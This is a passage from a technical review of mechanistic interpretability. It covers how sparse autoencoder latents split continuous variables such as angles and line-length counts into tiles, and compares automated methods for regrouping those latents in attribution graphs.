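| 150° | 30° | 120°, 150°, 180° | 150°, 180°, 210° | 6.83 | 150° | 180° |
| 60° | 90° | 30°, 60°, 90° | 120°, 150°, 180° | 6.83 | 60° | 150° |

The first two rows share no source latents, but the difference between the average angles is 30 degrees in both. If each latent is listed with its preferred angle, an analyst can see that these two graphs show the same rotation and that the third row shows a different one. Each latent in a group therefore needs its own coordinate in addition to the group's label.

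The tiles belong together only because they represent the same variable, and the usual criteria for supernodes wouldn't lead an analyst to group them. Tiles at opposite ends of the variable are never active on the same token, and they have different edges. The tiles also fail the criterion that grouped latents have effects with the same sign. In the circle example, each target latent has positive weights from five tiles and negative weights from another five.

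Standard intervention experiments can also mislead when the supernode is a set of tiles. Ameisen and colleagues test a supernode by reversing the sign of all its members' activations, then plot the total activation of each later supernode as a fraction of its original value. If the three active tiles represent 60 degrees, reversing all three gives the model a point at 240 degrees, which replaces the angle instead of removing it.

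The total activation of a later supernode is no more reliable. Suppose an intervention moves the variable from 60 to 90 degrees at full strength. If the supernode contains all twelve tiles, its total activation doesn't change, so the intervention seems to have had no effect. If it contains only the three tiles that were originally active, the total falls to 68% of its original value, which looks like partial suppression.

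The addition graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku avoids some of these problems because Ameisen and colleagues wrote the values into the labels, as in "sum near 92" or "ends in 5". They could do this because they had plotted each latent over all 10,000 pairs of numbers. Labels based on ordinary text examples usually don't contain such values. Patel and colleagues had a language model describe the latents in about 200 addition graphs from Gemma-2-2B, using five text passages per latent, and then group the latents by description. Only 12 of the 1,885 supernodes had names that referred to a step in the arithmetic. About two thirds were named after visible tokens, such as a digit or the plus sign, and most of the rest had names that indicated only that a number comes next.

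These groups still did well on a standard interpretability test. Given a supernode's description and ten latents, a language model picked the latent that belonged to the supernode 87% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Patel and colleagues concluded that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals the mechanism. The result is weaker evidence about the latents themselves, because the structure missing from the groups was found in studies of other models, and Gemma may not add in the same way.

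### How the line-breaking study began

In their first attempt, which failed, Gurnee and colleagues used probes and interventions. They deliberately did not use the attribution graph because they wanted to test whether latents were useful at all.

A probe needs a target value for every token, so researchers have to decide in advance what to measure. This is a problem if, for example, they train a probe on an early layer to predict the number of characters remaining in the line. A token at character 42 has 8 characters left on a 50-character line and 108 on a 150-character line. The count is available on that token, but the width is still on the newline tokens, so the probe would do badly even though the model has both numbers.

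The researchers got better leads from the attribution graph, which contained several edges from the previous newline to latents that predict a newline. These edges suggested that the newline tokens carried relevant information. The researchers then looked at the pair of latents that contributed most to the attention to those tokens and found that the model kept the count and the width separate.

But the latents were confusing at first. Dozens seemed to be vaguely about newlines and wrapped text, and reading the passages where they were most active didn't reveal how they differed. Arora and colleagues describe a related weakness of such passages, which highlight the token where a unit is active even when its activity depends on tokens much further back.

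One set of latents responds to how far short of the limit the previous line ended, which helps the model predict the first word of the next line. If a line of at most 50 characters breaks after 42, the next word must have at least eight letters, because a shorter one would have fitted along with its space. Gurnee and colleagues warn that it would be tempting to dismiss these as generic newline latents, a label that would miss the information they carry about the previous line's length.

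### From a few latents to a curve

The roles of the latents became clear only when the researchers tested them on synthetic text. Their procedure has seven steps, and later steps can reveal some mistakes from earlier ones.

The first step is to look for latents with neighbouring ranges in a graph. In this case, the starting point was two latents on the word "called". The line has 42 characters at that point, so the latent for counts of 45 to 65 was active slightly outside its supposed range. Ranges estimated from a few examples are only a first guess. The two latents might also have turned out to be subtypes of something with no natural order.

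The second step is to build text in which the variable changes. Wrapping the same prose at many widths separates the character count from the words. For example, when the opening of the Gettysburg Address is wrapped at 40 characters, "continent," ends at character 40 of its line, but at a width of 50 it ends at character 24. With enough text and enough widths, the effects of particular words should mostly average out. However, a latent may behave differently in synthetic text than in real documents, which also contain headings, code and lists.

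**3. Average every latent's activation at each value.** This produces the tuning curves, but an average can hide gaps in a latent's activity. Gurnee and colleagues found that layer 0 latents for short, medium and long tokens were inactive on some common tokens. They suspect that latents for those tokens had partly absorbed the information about length. A tuning curve would show such a gap only as a slightly lower average at that token's length.

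**Step 4 keeps the latents whose curves are smooth and vary strongly.** Ten latents passed this test for the character count. The smoothness requirement would exclude a latent that is active for every tenth value, like the last-digit latents that Bhalla and colleagues found for years. The variance threshold favours broad tiles. A latent active on 50 of the 150 counts has about seven times the variance of one active on five, if both have the same maximum activation. Narrow tiles are therefore easier to miss, and the count latents are narrowest near the start of the line.

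**5. Averaging the model's own activations at each value and applying PCA** gives the curve. This step doesn't use the dictionary, so a latent missed in the previous step can't distort the curve. But the curve still depends on the choice of variable and text, and PCA can produce smooth waves from data that contains no such structure.

**6. Check that the latents reconstruct the curve.** If the curve rebuilt from the latents differs greatly from the original, the group is incomplete. The comparison should cover length as well as direction, because removing the central tile in the circle example shortened the reconstruction without changing its direction.

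**7. Pass the curve through the weights of the heads that use it.** This test revealed the twist in a head that compares two variables. For a head that helps compute the count, Gurnee and colleagues instead passed the average embedding for each token length through the head's OV weights and compared the output with the probe vectors for each count. The comparison shows which counts the head promotes when it attends to short or long tokens.

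The last step can go wrong if the analyst picks the wrong head, or if the similarity measure leaves out something the head depends on. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, but attention scores depend on it, as well as on everything else represented on the two tokens, such as topic and punctuation. Gurnee and colleagues also measured how strongly the boundary heads attended to the newline at each distance from the limit, and the results matched the prediction from the weights.

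The procedure replaces a list of latents with a set of coordinates and a map between them. An analyst can then return to the original graph, place each count latent on the curve, and check whether the edges match the map.

### When a latent depends on two variables

The most serious errors come from latents that depend on a second variable. For example, three latents split the counts between about 20 and 45 by line width. Averaged over all widths, they would look like near duplicates, and an analyst might merge them into a supernode called "count 20–45". That label would describe the count accurately, but the merge would discard the information one of the latents carries about the limit.

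The opposite mistake is to treat a latent that tracks the characters remaining as a tile of the count. This mistake is easy to make when all the lines have the same width. Using several widths reveals it, because the latent's range shifts with the width, while the range of a true count latent does not change.

Even the varied widths in this study don't fully separate the two variables. A count of 30 can occur at 25 of the 28 widths, but a count of 140 can occur at only three. Every token with a count of 140 is therefore within ten characters of the limit, so the averages at the top of the range may partly reflect how close the line is to ending. Text with wider lines would help separate the two variables.

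The number of tokens since the last newline is another possible confound. Tokens average about 4.5 characters, so a latent that counted tokens would also have a smooth tuning curve for characters. The curve would be broader than that of a latent that counted characters, because ten tokens can be 30 characters or 60. An analyst could check for this by comparing lines of short words with lines of long ones.

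A more general remedy is to plot activation against both variables at once. Gurnee and colleagues did this for the break predictors, with characters remaining on one axis and the length of the next token on the other. The latents were active on one side of a diagonal, where the next token is longer than the space left. They would have looked like simple end-of-line detectors on a tuning curve for characters remaining alone.

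Two-dimensional plots need about 15 times as many tokens as one-dimensional plots for the same precision, because the synthetic text has 150 possible counts but 2,310 possible combinations of count and width. A third variable multiplies the number of combinations again. Analysts therefore have to choose which second variables to check, and they can miss any they don't think of.

### Which variables allow this

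The procedure requires an analyst to suspect the right variable and be able to change it. Character counts are ideal because a short program can wrap text at any width and label every token with the correct count. Tables also suit the procedure. Gurnee and colleagues used 20 synthetic Markdown tables and found latents for particular rows and columns by plotting activations against position in the table. They then made larger tables and found that the row and column numbers lie on curves much like the one for character counts.

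Many other variables have no obvious scale. It's easy to write a line of 42 characters, but hard to write 150 requests that become steadily more harmful while nothing else changes. If ten latents tiled harmfulness, an analyst might see ten slightly different latents for harmful requests, group them under one label, and have no way to order them. People could rate the requests, but their ratings might combine several things that the model represents separately. The first probes for line breaking had the same problem.

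Regrouping latents by hand takes a lot of work even when the variable is known, and Gurnee and colleagues call their study "an existence proof more than a general recipe". They had a task that the model performs well and an attribution graph that pointed to the right latents, but they still needed separate experiments for the count, the line width, the characters remaining and the length of the next word.

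## Can the regrouping be automated?

To order the count latents, Gurnee and colleagues needed a variable they could name, vary and measure. An automatic method has to find the groups without being given such a variable. It can use large amounts of ordinary text to search a whole dictionary for latents that cover the same manifold, or it can merge the nodes in one attribution graph that seem to do the same job. Researchers have tried both, but their work on graphs has mostly dealt with words and topics.

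### When does a dictionary keep a curve whole?

Bhalla and colleagues start by modeling the activation at each token as a sum of points from a few manifolds, such as one point on a curve for temperature and another on a curve for years. Each manifold lies in a k-dimensional subspace. For a circle, k is 2, even though a single angle locates a point on it.

A dictionary can represent such a manifold in three ways. In capture, the same group of at most k latents is active at every value, and only their strengths change. In shattering, each latent covers its own patch with little overlap, so the active latent changes as the variable does. In dilution, several redundant latents are active at every value, and the set changes gradually along the curve. The total number of latents is much larger than k, and no small group covers the whole manifold. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling.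 The twelve tiles on the circle, three of which are active at any angle, fall somewhere between the two.

Capture is harder than its definition suggests. Activations can't be negative, so two latents can only produce the angles between their decoder vectors, and a circle centred on zero needs at least three latents. Bhalla and colleagues also prove that a dictionary containing the right group will recover the manifold if every pair of decoder vectors has a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). For the six dimensions of the count curve, that limit is about 0.09. Neighbouring tiles on the twelve-tile circle have a similarity of 0.87, so the guarantee doesn't cover a dictionary with tiles like these.

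To see when each regime occurs, they built data from 48 known manifolds, six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, disks and line segments. They placed these in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space and made each sample by adding together points from a few of them. Then they trained SAEs with 512 latents, fixing the number of active latents at values from 3 to 25. The manifolds shattered at the smallest values and became diluted at the largest. In between, a small group of latents could reconstruct each manifold fairly well, and this worked best when the SAE kept about four latents active.

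Even that result falls short of the ideal. Each test sample contained four manifolds, which together need about ten dimensions on average. A budget of four active latents can't keep a complete group active for every manifold, so different latents within a group must still have been active on different samples.

The same measurement suggested dilution on real activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1-8B. Bhalla and colleagues used nine variables, including temperature, age, colour, weekday and sentence length. For each variable, they added SAE latents one at a time, always choosing the latent that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving well past k latents before it levelled off. This result is an average over the manifolds and all five types of SAE, so it could hide an exception.

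They also compared the SAEs with each other. Individual latents matched poorly between SAEs, but the responses to points on one manifold agreed closely. A group of tiles may therefore be more reproducible than its members, which is encouraging for regrouping. Some agreement was to be expected, though, since most of these SAEs reconstruct the same activations fairly accurately.

### Finding groups from co-activation

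Latents that represent the same variable should show some pattern in when they are active together. Simple counts are misleading, because a latent that is active almost everywhere co-occurs with everything, and two latents may co-occur only because their topics appear in the same documents. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets and neuroscientists have applied to nerve cells. Each latent i has a state sᵢ, which is +1 when the latent is active and −1 when it isn't. The probability of a whole pattern of states is

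p(s) ∝ exp( Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ )

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the direct relationship between latents i and j when all the other latents' states are fixed. Latent j switching on multiplies the odds that latent i is active by exp(4Jᵢⱼ). A coupling of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, −0.5 divides them by the same factor, and zero leaves them unchanged.

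Positive couplings throughout a group indicate capture, because all its latents are active together. Negative couplings indicate shattering, because when one latent is active the others are not, and a mixture indicates dilution. The grouping step uses the absolute values of the couplings, since negative couplings are also a sign that latents belong together. A standard community-detection algorithm then divides the latents into groups, and a PCA check keeps the groups whose activity is low-dimensional.

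Knowing which latents are never active together is useful for grouping tiles. On the twelve-tile circle, each latent is sometimes active with four others and never with the remaining seven. A method that looks only for joint activity connects a tile to its neighbours, but one that also uses strong negative couplings could connect it to tiles on the opposite side.

This idea has two difficulties, although the paper doesn't test either. Unrelated latents can exclude each other too, such as one for French prose and one for Python code, and only the PCA check would separate them. Exclusion is also hard to detect for rare variables. Suppose a variable appears on 1% of tokens and each tile is active on a quarter of those. Two unrelated latents as rare as one of these tiles would be active together only about six times in a million tokens. Finding no joint activity therefore means little without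 millions of tokens, unless another latent marks when the variable is present. Exclusion would be much easier to detect for the character count, which is present on almost every token.

Bhalla and colleagues compared the Ising couplings with four other measures of similarity. They took three manifolds (colours, weekdays and temperature), selected the three latents that best represented each, and checked which measures separated the nine latents into the right groups. The clearest separation came from Ising couplings and conditional co-activation, which is how often one latent is active given that another is. The cosine similarity of the decoder vectors and the correlation between activation strengths both failed. It makes sense that decoder similarity fails for tiles, because two tiles 90 degrees apart on the circle have a cosine similarity of zero, just like two unrelated latents.

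This small test has nine latents, which make 36 pairs, only nine of them within a group. With three latents per manifold, it can't show whether a measure connects the far ends of a long curve. The simpler measure did about as well as the Ising model, so the test doesn't show that the more complicated model is needed.

Bhalla and colleagues then ran the full procedure on an SAE with 32,768 latents, which has about 537 million possible couplings. It found separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, whose latents vary with the amount of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They present this last group as a hypothesis, without an experiment showing that the model uses it.

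They call this kind of recovery "a workaround, not a solution". The method is least reliable in the diluted regime, which is where trained SAEs mostly are. In their analysis, capture and shattering produce well-defined communities, but dilution does not. Latents that respond to several variables blur the groups further.

### How programs group the nodes of a graph

The methods for attribution graphs are narrower, because they only need to group the nodes that matter for one prompt or a family of prompts. They differ in the evidence they use for grouping nodes.

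The simplest evidence for deciding which latents to group is what they seem to mean. Patel and colleagues have a language model group latents by their descriptions. The model forms groups from the 50 most influential latents, assigns the rest in batches, and cleans up the result. Its instructions are to keep latents for a concept separate from latents that promote the corresponding word, and not to merge either with latents that suppress that word. The procedure ignores the nodes' layers, token positions and edges. It costs about 60 cents for a graph with 585 latents.

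They tested it on 100 questions like "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", where the model has to identify Texas before it can answer Austin. In 97 cases the program produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing that supernode lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying it raised the probability, so the groups correspond to something the model uses. But the approach depends on latents with clear meanings. The program grouped only 22% of the model's own MLP neurons, compared with 60% of transcoder latents.

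Arora and colleagues instead look at what activates a unit and what the unit then does. Their system, ADAG, works on the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For every neuron and prompt, it calculates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. It then compares two neurons by the cosine similarity of their input contributions, A, and of their output contributions, C. Negative similarities become zero, and the combined score is the harmonic mean

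S = 2AC / (A + C)

averaged over the prompts on which both neurons appear in the graph. If A is 0.9 and C is 0.1, the score is only 0.18, so a pair needs both similar causes and similar effects. If the two neurons never appear on the same prompt, the score is zero by definition. Finally, spectral clustering treats the scores as links in a network and divides the network into a number of clusters that the researcher chooses.

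On the Dallas question, switching off the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and made "Oklahoma" the second most likely answer. ADAG also rarely groups neurons with opposing effects together. With 16 clusters, 0.1% of the pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects on the outputs, compared with 14.4% for ordinary k-means clustering.

A third source of evidence is how a latent behaves when the prompt changes. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) have a language model write four or five variations on the original prompt, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas", and record the token on which each latent is most active in each. Fixed rules then classify each latent as detecting a particular word, representing a broader concept, expressing a relationship or promoting an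 upcoming word. Each latent takes its name from the relevant token, and latents with the same role and name form a supernode.

For the Dallas prompt, these rules placed 458 of 1,182 latents in eight supernodes. The subgraph had a completeness of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for a human-annotated version, but this comparison favours the program because the human version included only 21 latents. In a more informative test, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the supernodes for one state and amplified those for another. This redirected the model to the second state's capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% when they used random latents from the same layers. The rate was similar for characters and their books' authors, at 77.8%, but only 18.9% for paintings and their painters.

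Optimal transport compares latents by the whole sets of contexts in which they are active. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) represents each latent by the tokens on which it is most active. Each token becomes a point given by the model's hidden states at all layers and weighted by the latent's activation on that token. The distance between two latents is the least total effort needed to move one weighted set of points onto the other, where moving weight further takes more effort. A clustering algorithm then groups nearby latents into supernodes. Two latents can be close even if no token activates both, as long as they are active in similar contexts.

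### What these rules do to tiles

All four rules make sense for synonyms and for latents that duplicate each other. Tiles are different because they cover different values of the same variable. None of the papers tests its rule on latents with known positions along one variable, so the predictions in this table are inferences from how the rules work. The last row adds the Ising couplings for comparison.

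| Rule | Neighbouring tiles | Distant tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions (Patel and colleagues) | Together if both descriptions name the variable | Together if both descriptions name the variable |
| Causes and effects (Arora and colleagues) | Similar | Score of zero if they never share a prompt |
| Responses to probes (Birardi and Paulo) | Usually separate, because their names differ | Separate, because their names differ |
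| Optimal transport (Cao and colleagues) | Close | Far apart |
| Ising couplings (Bhalla and colleagues) | Positive coupling | Negative coupling, which also connects them |

A language model could in principle use latents' descriptions to group all the latents for one variable, for example by classing "1940s" and "1990s" as dates. But labels based on ordinary text often miss a latent's role, as happened with positions in a line and in the addition graphs. Even a correct group called "dates" would not record which latent stands for which decade.

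We can apply ADAG's rule to the circle by treating the twelve target latents as the outputs. The effects of two source tiles then have a cosine similarity equal to the cosine of the angle between the tiles, which is 0.87 for neighbours, 0.5 at 60 degrees, and zero or less at 90 degrees or more. If all the tiles respond to the same input token, A is 1 and the combined scores are 0.93, 0.67 and zero. Each tile is therefore linked to four others, and the links form a closed ring.

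If the researcher asks for as many clusters as there are separate variables, spectral clustering can keep the whole ring together, because a chain of neighbours connects opposite sides. If the researcher asks for more, it cuts the ring into arcs, and nothing in the variable determines where the cuts fall. To choose this number well, the researcher must know how many variables there are, which the method was supposed to discover.

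Addition provides some direct evidence. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and divided the neurons into 256 clusters. In the graph for 18 + 24, the clusters included "sums near 42", "sums near 60", "sums near 83" and "sums near 90". These are clusters of neurons, not dictionary latents, but the method clearly left the size of the sum split across several clusters. It also recovered the expected repetition, since the cluster for sums near 42 was active when the sum was about 40 or about 140.

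Switching off or doubling any single cluster left the model's top answer to 18 + 24 unchanged. With "sums near 42" switched off, the model still gave 42 a probability of 93.8%. Switching off "correct even sums" had a larger effect, lowering 42 to 74.2% and raising 40 to 7.8%. The weak effects could mean that other clusters compensate, as neighbouring tiles do on the circle, or that some of these clusters matter little. Testing all the sum-size clusters together would help distinguish these explanations, but someone would first have to recognise that they belong together.

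Probe prompting would probably put tiles of the same variable in different groups, because it names latents after tokens. A latent for start years around 1711 and one for years around 1760 would peak on different numbers and so receive different names. A character-count latent would have an unstable name, because the word at a given position changes from one prompt to the next. The rules discard latents whose role or name is consistent on fewer than 60% of the probes. The basic procedure could still be useful if the probes changed one quantity in small steps, because the recorded activations would then give a tuning curve for every latent. This would take far more than four or five probes.

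Optimal transport preserves more of the order than ADAG's score does. On a circle of radius 1, the distance between two narrow tiles is roughly 0.52 when they are 30 degrees apart, 1.41 at 90 degrees and 2 at 180. ADAG's score is zero at both 90 and 180 degrees. In a real model, each hidden state also contains the topic, the current word and much else, which could swamp a small difference in a count. Cao and colleagues report that their distance detects subtle differences between "digit addition" latents that other methods miss. This precision helps match latents across layers, but a program that simplified addition would have to group "_6 + _9" and "_7 + _8" as entries in the same table.

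### From a group to an operation

None of these five methods has reduced a tiled circuit to a single operation on a real attribution graph. Bhalla and colleagues group the latents of a single layer and don't trace circuits. The graph methods assign nodes to groups, but they don't show where each member of a group lies along a variable, and an analyst needs those positions to recognise a rotation.

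In principle, co-activation could supply the positions as well as the group. On the twelve-tile circle, each tile is active in three of every twelve equal arcs. It shares two of these with each immediate neighbour, one with each tile 60 degrees away, and none with the rest. If we write these numbers as a 12-by-12 table, its strongest pattern (the leading eigenvector) is constant across all the tiles. The next two, which are equally strong, are

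cos(30i°) and sin(30i°)

where i is the number of the tile. Plotting every latent by its entries in these two patterns puts the tiles back on a circle in the right order, without anyone having measured an angle.

The recovered circle has an arbitrary starting point and direction. If we recover the source and target tiles separately, the rotation by 30 degrees might therefore appear as 0 or 200 degrees, and we can find the true angle only by comparing with known values. We can still test whether the rotation is constant, because if it is, the virtual weights between the two ordered groups should form a straight diagonal band.

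A real dictionary would be much harder to handle than this example. Redundant latents would crowd some parts of the circle, and latents that also respond to a second variable would have no single position. The table of co-activations would reflect how common each value is in text, so the spacing would be uneven even if the order were right. To analyze a comparison inside an attention head, the program would also need the query-key weights. Bhalla and colleagues found that projecting the model's activations onto the span of a group's decoder vectors recovered the curve more faithfully than the latents' own activations did. This should help, because a program that had found two groups could look for the operation between the two subspaces without needing a clean position for every latent.

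### Dictionaries that keep a variable in one piece

Another option is to design a dictionary that doesn't split the variable. A standard latent can become stronger or weaker but can't change direction. A multidimensional latent has several decoder vectors and a vector of activations, and it is active when the activation vector is long enough. One two-dimensional latent could represent the entire circle. The length of its activation vector would show whether the variable was present, and the direction would give the angle.

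This would change the graph of the rotation completely. There would be one source node, one target node and one edge, and the edge would be a matrix:

| | Source coordinate 1 | Source coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target coordinate 1 | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| Target coordinate 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 |

These four numbers come from the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, and they replace the 144 virtual weights between the tiles. Contributions from different sources would still add up, but as vectors instead of single numbers. Prompts with angles of 60 and 150 degrees would share the same nodes and edge. If the sparsity penalty counted active latents instead of active dimensions, it would no longer favour tiles, because the circle would count as one latent at every angle.

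The difficulty is choosing how many dimensions each latent should have. The count curve needs six, so latents with only two dimensions would have to split it again, perhaps with one wave per latent. Latents with more dimensions than a variable needs could combine it with something unrelated, and the resulting matrices would be harder to read. These are predictions from the design, and an experiment would have to show how serious the problems are.

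Bilinear autoencoders use latents that multiply weighted sums of the input. If u and v are perpendicular directions in the plane of the circle, a latent can compute

(u · x)² + (v · x)²

which equals 1 at every point on the circle. Such a latent is active whenever the variable is present, whatever its value, and its weights identify the plane. It doesn't give the angle, which an analyst would have to read from the plane separately. Other products of this kind do vary with the angle, but without an added constant or linear term they give the same result for x and −x. They therefore can't tell 60 degrees from 240.

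Bhalla and colleagues also considered dictionaries that treat each latent as a point and reconstruct activations as weighted averages of nearby points. Although this seems natural for a curve, activations contain several variables at once, so each point has to stand for a particular combination of their values. Two circles with twelve positions each would need 144 points, whereas a dictionary that adds directions could cover them with 24 latents. Bhalla and colleagues prove that such points generally can't lie close to the separate manifolds. SpaDE, the dictionary of this type that they trained, explained only about 62% of the variance in Llama's activations, compared with roughly 85% for most of the ordinary SAEs.

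They note that researchers have accepted that features can have several dimensions, but most dictionaries still have one-dimensional latents. Neither they nor the four groups working on attribution graphs build circuits from multidimensional or bilinear latents, so the single matrix edge has been calculated only on a toy example. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues proposed a related design, a sparse mixture of linear transforms. It matches an MLP's Jacobian more closely, but that doesn't show that any of its matrices corresponds to a rotation in the model.
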